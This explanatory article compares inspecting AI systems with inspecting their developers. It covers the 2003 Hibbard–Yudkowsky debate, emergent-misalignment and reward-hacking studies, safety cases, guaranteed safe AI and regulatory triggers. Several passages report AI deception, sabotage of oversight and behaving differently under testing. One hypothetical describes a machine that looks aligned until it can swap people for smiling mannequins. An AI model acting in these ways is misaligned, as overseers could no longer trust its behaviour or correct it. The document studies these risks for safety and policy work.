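# Verifying AI safety by examining the system or by examining its developer

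## What an inspector can examine, and how the question was first argued

In artificial intelligence (AI) safety, verification means checking whether a system is as safe as its developer claims. The checker may be a government regulator or an auditor hired by the developer, and might one day be a foreign inspector acting under a treaty. The checker can judge safety in two ways. Design-based assessment examines the system's specification, training, internals and behaviour. Developer-based assessment examines the organisation's competence, procedures and record, and the reliability of its staff.

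Older industries have for decades examined both the product and the people responsible for it. Aviation authorities test aeroplanes and approve the companies that make them, and nuclear regulators review reactor designs and license the operators. The right mix for AI is still unsettled, partly because nobody can yet inspect a modern AI system the way an engineer inspects a wing.

### The objects of inspection

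The core of an AI system is a *model*, a large network of simple arithmetic operations. The model's behavior depends on its *weights*, the numbers the network applies to its inputs at each step. Large models have many billions of them. *Training* sets the weights. A training program gives the model examples or scores its attempts at tasks, and after each round shifts the weights slightly in a direction that should improve the score. The *AI system* is the model together with the software, tools and safeguards around it, such as a filter that blocks certain requests. *Frontier developers* are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability.

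An inspector can examine five kinds of thing:

| Object | What the inspector looks at | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The system's answers and actions, in ordinary use and in structured tests (*evaluations*) | Design-based |
| Internals | The weights, and the activity inside the model while it runs | Design-based |
| Specification and training records | The developer's account of how the system ought to behave; the data, objectives and logs of its training | Mostly design-based |
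| Organisation | Procedures for testing, release, security and accidents; the company's past record | Developer-based |
| Individuals | The competence, background and reliability of people with access to the system | Developer-based |

Anyone with a user account can study a model's behaviour. The weights and training records are usually on machines that the developer controls, and an inspector who wants them needs *white-box access*, meaning access to more than the model's answers. Design-based assessment therefore usually depends on the developer's cooperation. Training records are evidence about both the model and the developer's staff. They show what went into the model, and a log with three weeks missing is also evidence about how the company works.

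### What "design" means for a trained model

A building inspector can compare a finished staircase with the architect's drawing. An auditor of ordinary software can read the source code, where a programmer wrote each line for a reason. A trained model has no such blueprint. Engineers choose its architecture (the arrangement of the network), its training data, and its objective (the score that training is meant to raise). Training then produces the weights, which nobody sets one by one. The model can therefore give dangerous advice even if no line of code instructs it to.

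"Inspecting the design" can mean examining any of several things. An inspector can read the specification to learn what the developer wanted. The architecture shows the network's size and connections but very little about its behavior, because one architecture trained on two sets of data produces two quite different models. The data and the objective show what the training rewarded. Only the weights are the finished model, and researchers can so far interpret them only in part.

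A model can learn something other than what its training rewarded. In *Magical Categories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky counts the concepts a model could learn from black-and-white pictures 256 pixels on a side. Each picture has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A concept such as "smile" sorts every picture into yes or no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts. To single out one of them by examples alone, a trainer would have to label every possible picture. Any real training set is tiny by comparison and leaves a vast number of concepts that agree about all the labelled pictures but disagree about others. Which of these the model learns depends on the learning method's *inductive bias*, its built-in preference for some generalisations over others.

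Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with a story that he admits may be a legend. Army researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. It correctly classified another 100 photographs that they had held back, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The researchers in the story were honest and followed good practice by holding back half the photographs, but those photographs had the same flaw as the ones used for training.

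The counting argument proves that examples alone do not determine what a model learns. It leaves open whether the model will usually learn the wrong thing, and trained networks do sort new photographs well in many everyday uses. An inspector still needs evidence about the particular model they are examining.

### The exchange of May 2003

People argued over whom and what to inspect long before any AI system warranted inspection. In May 2003, Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the question for three weeks on AGI and SL4, two mailing lists about machines more intelligent than people. Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, developed software for scientific visualisation and had written a book on intelligent machines. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research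 Institute.

Hibbard was criticizing Yudkowsky's argument against regulation in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a long treatise on how to build an AI that benefits people and does not harm them. Yudkowsky wrote that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to solve the problem. He thought a review board could do some good without being cleverer than these researchers, but only if the leading group included so many projects that at least one was less competent than the board. That benefit had to be weighed against the chaos of the board enforcing its ideas on everyone else. This argument amounts to trusting developers without assessing them, since the only sign of a project's ability was that it was ahead.

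The treatise also considers what an inspector could verify. An inspector could, with effort, check some features of a Friendly design, such as whether the AI treats its programmers' statements about its goals as evidence to interpret. Yudkowsky saw no way to verify others, such as whether the programmers had avoided rationalising when they explained their choices to the AI. That is a question about the people, although it arises during a design review. He compared the problem to a law requiring programmers to write modular code, meaning code in cleanly separated parts. A programmer who does not grasp the idea will produce code that looks modular but probably isn't. He concluded that no law could be both objectively checkable in court and sufficient to guarantee a Friendly AI.

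In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, posted on 9 May, Hibbard (2003) replied that history teaches "the danger of trusting the good intentions of individuals". He also gave a reason for distrust that did not depend on anyone's character. Researchers would make the breakthroughs, but the corporations and governments that could afford the largest machines would decide what those machines were for, and they would choose profit or political and military power. He wanted a public agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules. He also complained that SIAI's guidelines used words like "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. In a message on 16 May 2003, he explained his worry that powerful people would exploit this vagueness to build AIs that served themselves.

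In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky (2003), writing in the thread *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, argued that the danger was someone destroying the world by accident, since few people want to do it on purpose. Given enough computing power, he wrote, people who did not understand what they were doing might still produce an AI. He listed six assumptions he took Hibbard to be making and rejected them all, including the assumption that government workers could look at an AI design and tell whether it was safe. He also argued that no guidelines he could write would protect a project whose researchers did not understand enough to have written them themselves, and he saw no chance of forcing a safe design on a builder who opposed it.

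Hibbard feared bad motives, and a legally enforced outside check is a natural remedy for those. Yudkowsky feared incompetence, which inspectors who understand the problem less well than the builder can do little about. In his *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005), Hibbard read SIAI's newer theory as holding that designers with good intentions and designers with evil ones were equally likely to produce an unfriendly AI, though he called the section in question confused. If that were true, an inspector who established a builder's good intentions would learn nothing about the likely result and would need to measure competence instead. Yudkowsky had answered in 2001 that the most able people would be in front, but this is hard to reconcile with what he wrote later. In *Magical Categories* he called most of those who wanted to build such an AI utterly unsuited to the task, and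 remarked that no one has to pass a certification test before talking about AI morality. By then he had dropped the ideas of *Creating Friendly AI*, as he said on the mailing lists in 2006.

Hibbard addressed the ability of officials in his reply of 11 May 2003, pointing out that people already expect government workers to regulate the design and operation of nuclear plants. In a message of 26 May 2003, he put the burden on designers to satisfy regulators, many of them very able, that a design was safe, so officials would not have to decode it unaided. He expected that if some clever designers refused to cooperate, others just as clever would. He agreed that no one could trace or predict an AI's detailed thoughts, but said an inspector could predict that it would try to satisfy its values, by which he meant the quantities that its learning process works to increase. He therefore considered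 the values the part of the design to examine.

Although he advocated design review, he also wanted some people vetted. In the same reply of 11 May, he wrote that the "teachers" of young AIs should be well-adjusted, publicly monitored, and screened as people who control major weapons are. This would apply individual vetting where a person's influence on the machine was most direct, much as today's screening programmes concentrate on people with access to something dangerous.

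The underlying disagreement was about how quickly AI would advance. Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher on the list, suggested that the real division was between people who expected a *hard takeoff*, in which one AI improves itself very fast after a single insight, and people who expected gradual progress. Inspection requires something to inspect and enough time to act on the findings. Hibbard expected years or even decades between the first intelligent machines and the rapid rise that would follow, and he thought regulation at the stage research had reached in 2003 would do more harm than good. Yudkowsky was concerned with the fast case, and was willing to let ordinary politics handle powerful software that could not improve itself rapidly.

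The nuclear comparison is weaker than Hibbard thought. A reactor's designer and its regulator work from the same physics, and the regulator can redo the designer's calculations. Neither man claimed that a comparable theory of safe AI existed. Moving the burden of proof to the designer saves the inspector work, but it doesn't settle what the designer has to prove. Under Hibbard's scheme, the designer had to prove compliance with a regulation, which would show that the AI was safe only if the regulation was right.

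### Hibbard's draft rule

Yudkowsky asked for a single specific rule, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. He said every previous advocate of AI regulation had failed to name one. Hibbard responded to the challenge in a message of 29 May 2003, after warning that he had no practical experience of regulation or law enforcement.

His rule covered any artefact that learns, meaning that its responses to inputs change over time, and that can perform at least N mathematical operations per second. He guessed that N was about 10^15. Such a machine had to have human happiness as its only initial *reinforcement value*, the quantity it learns to increase. An algorithm would measure this happiness, and experts in human behaviour would train the algorithm on labelled examples (supervised learning) to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language.

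The idea came from *Super-intelligent Machines*, in which Hibbard (2001) argued against governing intelligent machines by laws of conduct. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried that a superintelligent machine would look for loopholes in them, as a lawyer might. He preferred to set the machine's goals, and compared the regulations he had in mind to safety rules for cars and household chemicals.

He meant the threshold to permit weather forecasting and similar work but cover anything much more intelligent than a person. It was 25 times higher than the 4 × 10^13 operations per second of the sort of computing centre where he expected machine intelligence to appear first. Harmless learning programs above the threshold could get exemptions case by case, with inspections to confirm their use.

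Hibbard sketched two ways to enforce the rule. Under the strict one, only a government project like the Manhattan Project could build such machines. To catch others, the state would watch large computers and expert designers, and recruit informers among the designers. Chips capable of more than roughly 10^11 or 10^12 operations per second might shut down if they detected they were part of a large cluster without an inspection certificate, or the state might allow their sale only to inspected server centres. The milder version also allowed licensed private projects. Inspectors would join their design teams, a forerunner of today's embedded evaluators, and the designers would have to convince the inspectors that the design complied. Under both versions, the US National Academies of Engineering and Science would oversee a review of every design.

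An inspector could check much of this. They could calculate operations per second from the hardware, and read the code and training set-up to see whether the machine learns and whether the happiness recogniser is its only initial source of reward. The draft leaves out the screening of teachers, and only the behaviour experts' qualifications count. Hibbard listed several ways events might overtake the plan, including a project that reached human-level intelligence with 10^11 operations per second, a ten-thousandth of his threshold.

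### Where the rule fails

Yudkowsky replied less than two hours later, objecting to the value itself rather than the enforcement machinery. He argued, in a message preserved in Hibbard's reply of 30 May 2003, that a drug that makes people euphoric would satisfy the value, as would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" with happy expressions. The reward depends on what the recogniser registers as happy, and a sufficiently powerful machine can produce faces, voices and gestures that meet that test with no happy people behind them.

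Most importantly for an inspector, he then argues that the design would appear to work for as long as the AI lacked the physical means to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, so the inspector would see it pleasing people.

Suppose the scheme works exactly as Hibbard intended. The builder sincerely wants humanity to be happy and passes any background check, the teachers are kind and stable, and the recogniser comes from real experts. The embedded inspectors correctly find that the design complies, then watch the machine make people happy for a year. If Yudkowsky is right, the machine is still lethal. Developer-based assessment finds no fault because the builder has none of the kind it is meant to detect, and design-based assessment finds none because the standard itself contains the mistake.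 Hibbard himself fits the description of the sincere builder. When the quarrel resumed in 2006, Yudkowsky granted that Hibbard did not believe his proposal would destroy the world, although Yudkowsky thought it would.

This thought experiment concerns a machine that nobody had built, and it doesn't measure how likely the bad outcome is. It establishes only that good faith and compliance together do not amount to safety unless somebody has also examined the standard. Yudkowsky wrote on 29 May 2003 that the draft was itself an example of the problem with legislation, because Congress could not understand how little it knew.

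Hibbard replied that the mannequin example assumes a stupid machine. He described intelligence as a simulation of the world that predicts the long-term effects of actions. A machine with a good simulation would learn to connect happiness with family life, food, freedom, friends and worthwhile work, and drug addiction with misery. A baby starts with simple values about warmth, milk and smiles, and develops them through learning into love for its mother. Hibbard also used himself as an example. He valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, and it had never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

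Hibbard also argued that Yudkowsky's objection would apply to any value defined in observable terms, and that SIAI had avoided it only by leaving its own supreme goal undefined. Designers can interpret an undefined goal however they like. This is a strong point for a regulator. Hibbard's standard may have been wrong, but an inspector could check compliance with it, while SIAI's wording was too vague for an inspector to find anyone in breach of it.

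The reply is weaker against the mannequin objection. With a better simulation of the world, a machine can predict more accurately which actions will raise its reward, but the simulation does not change what the reward measures. Hibbard cares about his wife, so he would not swap her for a recording, whereas the recogniser in his draft rule responds only to her face, voice and gestures.

The argument resumed in June 2006, when Yudkowsky criticised the 2001 proposal in a draft book chapter and asked whether such an AI would cover the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Two draft papers*, objected that any superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do and would not mistake a picture for a real face. His *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) called the scenario contradictory because it required an AI intelligent enough to control a galaxy but unable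 to tell a face from a drawing.

Under the same subject line, Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, answered that nobody would be fooling the machine, because it works from the learned classifier and has no separate copy of its designers' wishes to check it against. While the AI is young, it cannot make molecular faces, so no trainer can mark one as "not a smile". Once it can make them, it can make enough to outweigh any frown. This seems the better argument, because being able to tell two things apart does not determine which of them counts towards the reward.

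Hibbard had meanwhile changed the design in a 2004 paper, replacing the fixed recogniser with one that keeps learning and is reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognises. Later in June, Hibbard (2006) also drew on psychological research that separates passing pleasure from long-term satisfaction with life. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference in the 2004 version, because an AI that learned from human agreement could mass-produce whatever its classifier took for agreement. The revision does let people correct the recogniser after training, which the first design did not, but only while the AI still depends on real people for its signals.

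Hibbard never got an answer he accepted on enforcement. In May 2006 he submitted *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* to the organisers of a conference at Stanford. He asked whether, if government was not to impose the safe design, SIAI meant to build its AI first and take over the world before governments could react. His later proposal, in *Open Source AI*, required less of officials. He doubts that anyone can prove a design will stay friendly as it evolves, and recommends publishing it so that as many people as possible can search it for errors. He describes the designers and managers of AI as agents for the whole of humanity, as exposed to corruption as any other agents. He concedes that malicious or incompetent builders could also use a published design, but answers that good and competent ones must stay ahead of them.

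## The case for examining the AI system itself

Supporters of design-based assessment argue that the harm comes from the system itself. If a medical chatbot recommends the wrong dose, the patient suffers the same injury however careful the developer was. Supporters also argue that a developer's intentions are a poor guide to what a trained model will do, that developers want their own products to pass, and that evidence about a product can persuade people who don't trust its developer.

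### Intentions and trained models

Yudkowsky's counting argument left open how often a model learns the wrong thing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways a model can fail to learn what its builder intended. First, the builder has to turn the goal into something a training program can score, and what they write down usually differs from what they meant. Second, even if the written goal is right, the model may learn something else that earns a high score, such as taking control of the scoring.

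A 2025 experiment shows that training can also change a model's behaviour on subjects far from the training material. Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. The 6,000 examples paired requests for Python code with answers that contained security holes. The resulting model recommended crimes and praised dictators when asked questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, where misalignment means behaviour that conflicts with what the developer wanted. The team saw misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions it had selected and 6% of the time on 48 questions it had fixed in advance, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026). When the team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course,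 most of the effect disappeared.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and extended it to eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions, each with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. They fine-tuned separate copies of the model on each kind of answer, then asked each copy 44 test questions. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Only the copies trained on wrong answers became misaligned. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, a copy fine-tuned only on bad car maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment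 than obviously wrong ones, and a reviewer of the training data is more likely to miss them.

No honest developer sets out to train a model on thousands of pieces of bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that well-meaning companies usually get malicious models. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on text that people had written naturally, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original was already slightly misaligned. *Reward hacking*, in which a model finds a way to score well in training without doing the task, is closer to ordinary practice. OpenAI's team found that reward hacking on real coding tasks increased deception and sabotage of oversight but didn't cause broad misalignment. Anthropic, another frontier developer, gave a model hints about manipulating its rewards and trained it in real programming environments. The Decoder's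 *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that models which learn to cheat in this way can drift into deception and sabotage, and that strict instructions not to cheat, though well intended, made this more likely.

Research in 2026 suggests that the tendency toward misalignment is in the model before fine-tuning begins. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a freely available model with 14 billion weights, read identical answers twice, once with a note that the speaker was dangerously reckless and once with a note that the speaker was cautious. The differences in the model's internal activity, averaged over many answers, gave a small set of directions that seem to represent the kind of person speaking. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random set of the same size changed nothing.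 Adding them without any fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activates similar features in four other models, and found stories about villains and domination. If they are right, a developer can give a model the features that contribute to misalignment simply by training it on web text.

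The size of the effect is much less certain than its existence. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight Llama model on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. But in Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs on insecure code, the rate was only 1.8% to 5.2%, and the security-course version, which should have been harmless, did slightly worse at 4.5% to 8.0%. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), misaligned models seemed to recover after a handful of good examples, but differences in the length of the answers explained most of the recovery. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reviews work in which rates changed substantially when a different judge, usually another model, scored the same answers. A regulator should not treat any of these percentages as a measure of risk, but they do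 show that reading the training data, or knowing why someone chose it, is not enough to predict how the model will behave.

### The builder's interest in passing

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for regulating frontier AI in the United States, opens with the case of a drug that killed more than 100 people. In 1937 a chemist at the S.E. Massengill company made a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. The company's control laboratory tested its flavour, appearance and fragrance, and cleared it. Massengill shipped 633 crates. After doctors in Oklahoma reported deaths, a laboratory of the American Medical Association became the first to test the product for toxicity, and found a poison used as antifreeze. In 1938 Congress passed a law that made companies submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it.

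The staff at the control laboratory may all have been honest. They ran the tests that were relevant to whether customers would take the medicine, and nobody with a different interest had the power to require other tests. AI developers also choose which tests to run and when to stop testing. *Certified Safe* adds that developers compete intensely, and that a few companies get the rewards of a release while everyone bears the risks.

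Market pressure only partly corrects this. Buyers who can't observe quality before buying won't pay more for it, so a seller gains little by making a safer product.

This argument supports having an independent judge more than it supports any particular choice of what to inspect. An outside auditor has no more stake in the result when reviewing a company's procedures than when testing its model. The 1937 case favours testing the product only because a toxicity test was available and gave a clear answer.

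### Evidence that an outsider can check

The most developed argument for product evidence comes from ordinary software. In the US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee of experts treats software as "guilty until proven innocent" and puts the burden of proof on the developer. It asks for three things:

- **Explicit claims.** The developer states which properties the system has, under what assumptions about its surroundings, and with what level of confidence, preferably as a number.
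- **Evidence.** The developer writes a *dependability case*, an argument that the claimed properties follow from the system and the assumptions. Testing alone is rarely enough, so the case also needs analysis, which may include mathematical proof.
- **Expertise.** The developer may use any method, and therefore needs the skill to choose well and to justify departures from good practice.

The National Research Council committee would not accept a good development process as evidence of a good product. A factory can test a sample of its bolts and infer the quality of the rest, because one process made them all, but software teams rarely make the same thing twice. The committee warned that "even an organization with the very best process can produce seriously flawed software". It said that claims of extraordinary dependability are unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible, when they rest on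 process alone.

The committee based this judgement on experience. It complained that the field had too little data on software failures, and on which methods prevented them, to measure how closely process and product are related. Although it opposed process evidence, it also credited much of the excellent record of aircraft software to the industry's safety culture, and suspected that the main benefit of the aviation software standard was the culture it encouraged.

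A written case helps with a problem Yudkowsky raised in the 2003 debate. He doubted that government workers could look at an AI design and tell whether it was safe. The committee's rule of thumb is that reviewing a case should take at most a tenth of the resources needed to construct it. An official who could never have designed the system may still be able to follow an argument written to be checked. Mathematical proof is the extreme case. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a program of a few hundred lines can check one. The reviewer has to understand that program and the statement being proved, but can ignore the proof itself and the reputation of whoever found it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this kind of checking with nuclear treaties, which countries signed partly because each could verify what the others were doing.

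The committee's method is hard to apply to AI because the method relies on small, simple components. The committee expected that developers could gather compelling evidence at reasonable cost only for such components, and advised making each critical property depend on one or a few of them. A model with billions of weights is too large to be one, so a convincing case that an AI system is safe would probably rest on simpler parts around the model, such as a mechanism that stops it from sending money or running code without permission.

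### Approval before release

Under *approval regulation*, a company cannot legally sell a product, and in some versions cannot develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on tests of the product itself. *Certified Safe* adapts the US scheme for certifying aircraft designs. The adapted scheme would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, much as Hibbard's draft rule covered machines above a certain speed.

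The company would first apply for permission to train. In the application, it would describe the model, estimate how the model's capabilities will develop and set out security measures for the regulator to verify. During training, the regulator would write a list of requirements for release and the company would plan experiments to show that the model meets each one. Once the model was finished, the company would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. Approval would come with conditions on how the company may use the model and what it must keep monitoring.

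Such a decision usually rests on a *safety case*, which is the more common name for the committee's dependability case. Suppose a developer claims that its system won't help an amateur make a biological weapon. The safety case would break this into smaller claims, for example that the model fails at certain laboratory planning tasks, that a filter catches most requests for such help, and that thieves can't easily copy the weights and run them without the filter. Each claim would have its own evidence and assumptions, so a reviewer could challenge one specifically, such as by pointing out that the developer tested the filter only in English.

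A safety case applies to a particular use. The committee gives the example of guidance software that worked in the Ariane 4 rocket but failed catastrophically when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, where its assumptions about the flight no longer held. Similarly, a model's approval as a tutor is little evidence that it can safely control a power station.

*Certified Safe* acknowledges weaknesses in the scheme. Nobody has a complete list of requirements that would guarantee a model is ready for release, or reliable experiments for testing each one. A computation threshold may let dangerous models through or flag harmless ones. A company might also use a model internally without approval, and the regulator would have to detect this.

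### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want stronger assurance than tests provide, noting that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Tests can miss failures, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. The researchers' alternative, *guaranteed safe AI*, requires a mathematical guarantee built from three parts. A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

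One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model would describe how molecular structure relates to disease, and the specification would require the machine to refuse sequences that could be used to produce pathogens or poisons. Before the machine could fill an order, the verifier would have to show that the risk was below a set limit. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI that proposes the sequences was built, or on whether anyone understands that AI. Among proposals for design-based assessment, this one relies least on the developer's character.

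The proposal grades verifiers from level 0, which gives no numerical guarantee, to level 10, which is a proof short enough for a person to read. A standard set of tests reaches only level 2, but a strong guarantee needs level 8 or above.

Any such guarantee is limited by the accuracy of the world model. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps, the system will meet its specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a thousand and the system takes 1,000 steps, that minimum is about 37%. Raising it to 99.9% over the same 1,000 steps requires reducing ε to about one in a million.

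### Whether the world can be specified

The main objection is that real environments and human goals are hard to describe mathematically. An engineer can model an aeroplane's controls, but a chatbot affects people, and no one has an accurate mathematical model of people. A specification that forbids "harmful" advice needs a definition of harm, and people disagree about what counts. Developers can substitute something measurable, but a strong optimiser may then satisfy the measure without achieving the intended goal, a problem known as *Goodhart's law*. Yudkowsky's smiling mannequins, which would satisfy Hibbard's happiness recogniser without anyone being happy, are an example. Even a valid proof that the machine obeyed Hibbard's rule would not have ensured that it made people happy.

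Dalrymple and colleagues raise the objection themselves and offer several replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model yields a weak guarantee. It can also include a range of things people might do, and the verifier can require safety in every case. They argue that if an AI could carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, that would show that accurate models of the world are possible. They also say that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes them explicit, so a regulator can dispute them.

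The last reply is the strongest, because a regulator can challenge a stated assumption about patients' weights or drivers' reaction times, while a company that has only run tests may not know what it assumed. The argument from dangerous AI is weaker, because a capable machine might have an accurate model of the world that no inspector could read. By the proposal's own account, accuracy and readability may conflict when the subject is human behaviour. An AI can also do serious damage without reliable plans. For now, the method suits narrow tasks with clear rules, such as blocking logins without the right password, much better than it suits a general assistant.

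The largest public attempt to develop the idea has moved in that direction. Dalrymple led Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder. In its original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers", which would check its outputs against a formal specification. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the programme had stopped a planned strand of machine-learning research because ordinary frontier models were improving so fast that a specialised team no longer seemed worth funding. He had also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected.

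In May 2026 the programme's new director, Nora Ammann, announced in *Safeguarded AI* that the £18 million set aside for that strand had gone to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. She thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and said the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, where proof has worked before. In an earlier project by DARPA, the US defence research agency, formally verified software withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The effort needed to prove software correct has historically risen steeply with the software's size, but Ammann hopes that AI can now do much of the work. ARIA was still inviting proposals in autumn 2026, with a cut-off of 31 October, according to its *Safeguarded AI* page.

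ARIA attributes the change to the pace of AI and to international politics, and does not report a failed attempt to build a gatekeeper. But the programme's first goal is now to use AI to produce software that others can verify, which is a different task from verifying a frontier model. A regulator who wants a proof that a general-purpose assistant is safe has no working example to follow.

### The system examined and the system in use

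Even a perfect examination covers only the system that the inspector saw. The National Research Council committee, despite its doubts about process, accepted that a dependability case must appeal to process to show that the software in the field is the software that was tested and analyzed. Ammann likewise concedes that a regulator who receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in question.

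A small change to an AI system can matter a great deal. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned, and Wang and colleagues reversed the effect with 200 harmless examples. A developer that fine-tunes a model after approval, or switches off one of its filters, is running a system that nobody has examined. An inspector can record a digital fingerprint of the approved weights and later compare it with a fingerprint of the weights in use. But the weights in use are on the developer's machines, so somebody has to vouch that the inspector received the right copy. The committee therefore wanted evaluators to also assess the organisation providing the evidence, including its staff's qualifications and its record of producing dependable software.

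## The case for examining the developer

The National Research Council committee wanted evidence about the organisation to supplement evidence about the product. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan would put the organisation first. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), which Ball co-wrote before he joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, they argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to companies and treat models as one part of what those companies do. They call this *entity-based regulation*.

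The proposal has two parts, and a legislature could adopt either without the other. The first is the *trigger*, the fact that brings a developer under the rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a fact about the company, such as how much it spends, whereas earlier bills used a fact about a model. The second is what the regulator examines once the rules apply. They want the regulator to examine the company's activities as a whole, including its security, staff and internal controls.

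They want lawmakers to rely less on model-based rules, but still expect a company-wide regime to include some requirements for particular models. They also describe a mixed law, under which training a single very large model would bring all of a company's risky activities under supervision. They say this could be a sensible step towards a trigger based on the company alone.

### What should trigger regulation

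Their sample clause covers any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration, and a law could set another sum, count only spending on computing, or combine several tests. By their estimate, five to ten American companies were building frontier systems in 2025. A high threshold would exempt start-ups and let an agency with few experts concentrate on those companies.

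Most earlier proposals, like the one in *Certified Safe*, set a threshold for training computation, or *compute*. The European Union's AI Act adds scrutiny at 10^25 operations, and California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models above 10^26. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* points out that a developer can estimate compute before training and an inspector can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also spares small companies and university researchers. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written before GPT-5 came out, added that frontier language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute.

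OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a question at length before answering, in the month of the veto. Its answers improve with more computing time per question, so its training compute is a poorer guide to what it can do. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a far smaller version that did better than many frontier models at mathematics and programming. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside the California bill. OpenAI had not disclosed the model's training compute, so they infer this from a paper by Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, that put o1-mini at about 100 billion weights. They warn that this number may be wrong.

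Compute thresholds can also cover too much. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold eventually applies to ordinary models and to companies nowhere near the frontier. An agency could keep raising the threshold, but compute would remain a poor indicator if progress came from other sources. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a post in Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, had already observed that developers have a reason to economise on compute even without regulation, because they have to pay for it.

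Compute is also becoming harder to define. Developers once spent about 99% of a model's training compute on the first stage, learning to predict text. By 2025, industry observers put the later stages at 10% to 20% of the total. A law would have to specify whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the compute used in a failed run that engineers restarted from a saved copy. If a model keeps learning after release, the law would also have to define when training ends. Developers would have a stake in these definitions. Toner and Fist, who held a series of workshops on regulating frontier AI, compare the problem with the American rule that banks report transactions above $10,000, which led many people to split large payments into smaller ones.

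Companies can manipulate spending figures too. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) criticises the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that developers count only end-to-end training and leave out repeated calculations and abandoned branches. This would let them omit much of their development work. Under a spending trigger, a company might also book its researchers' salaries to some other product. But using an annual total for the whole company avoids having to decide which model a failed experiment belonged to.

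Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a cruder form of evasion, in which a developer divides its research among several subsidiaries so that each stays below $1 billion. Courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat companies under common control as one, and the split would be easy to notice because there are so few frontier developers. Companies under separate control are harder to deal with. a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds* notes that several developers may train one model in turn, each paying for part of it. a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in start-ups, prefers a revenue trigger, which some current laws use. Revenue is easier to audit, but a revenue trigger would miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale.

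### The incentive not to look

A law could avoid such proxies by targeting dangerous properties directly, for example by covering any model with a strong tendency to deceive people. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would discourage companies from testing for those properties, since finding one would bring them under regulation. That would hurt the public, which depends on large developers for much of what it knows about the risks of frontier systems. Researchers also disagree about how to measure such properties, and some may emerge during training, when they are hardest to detect.

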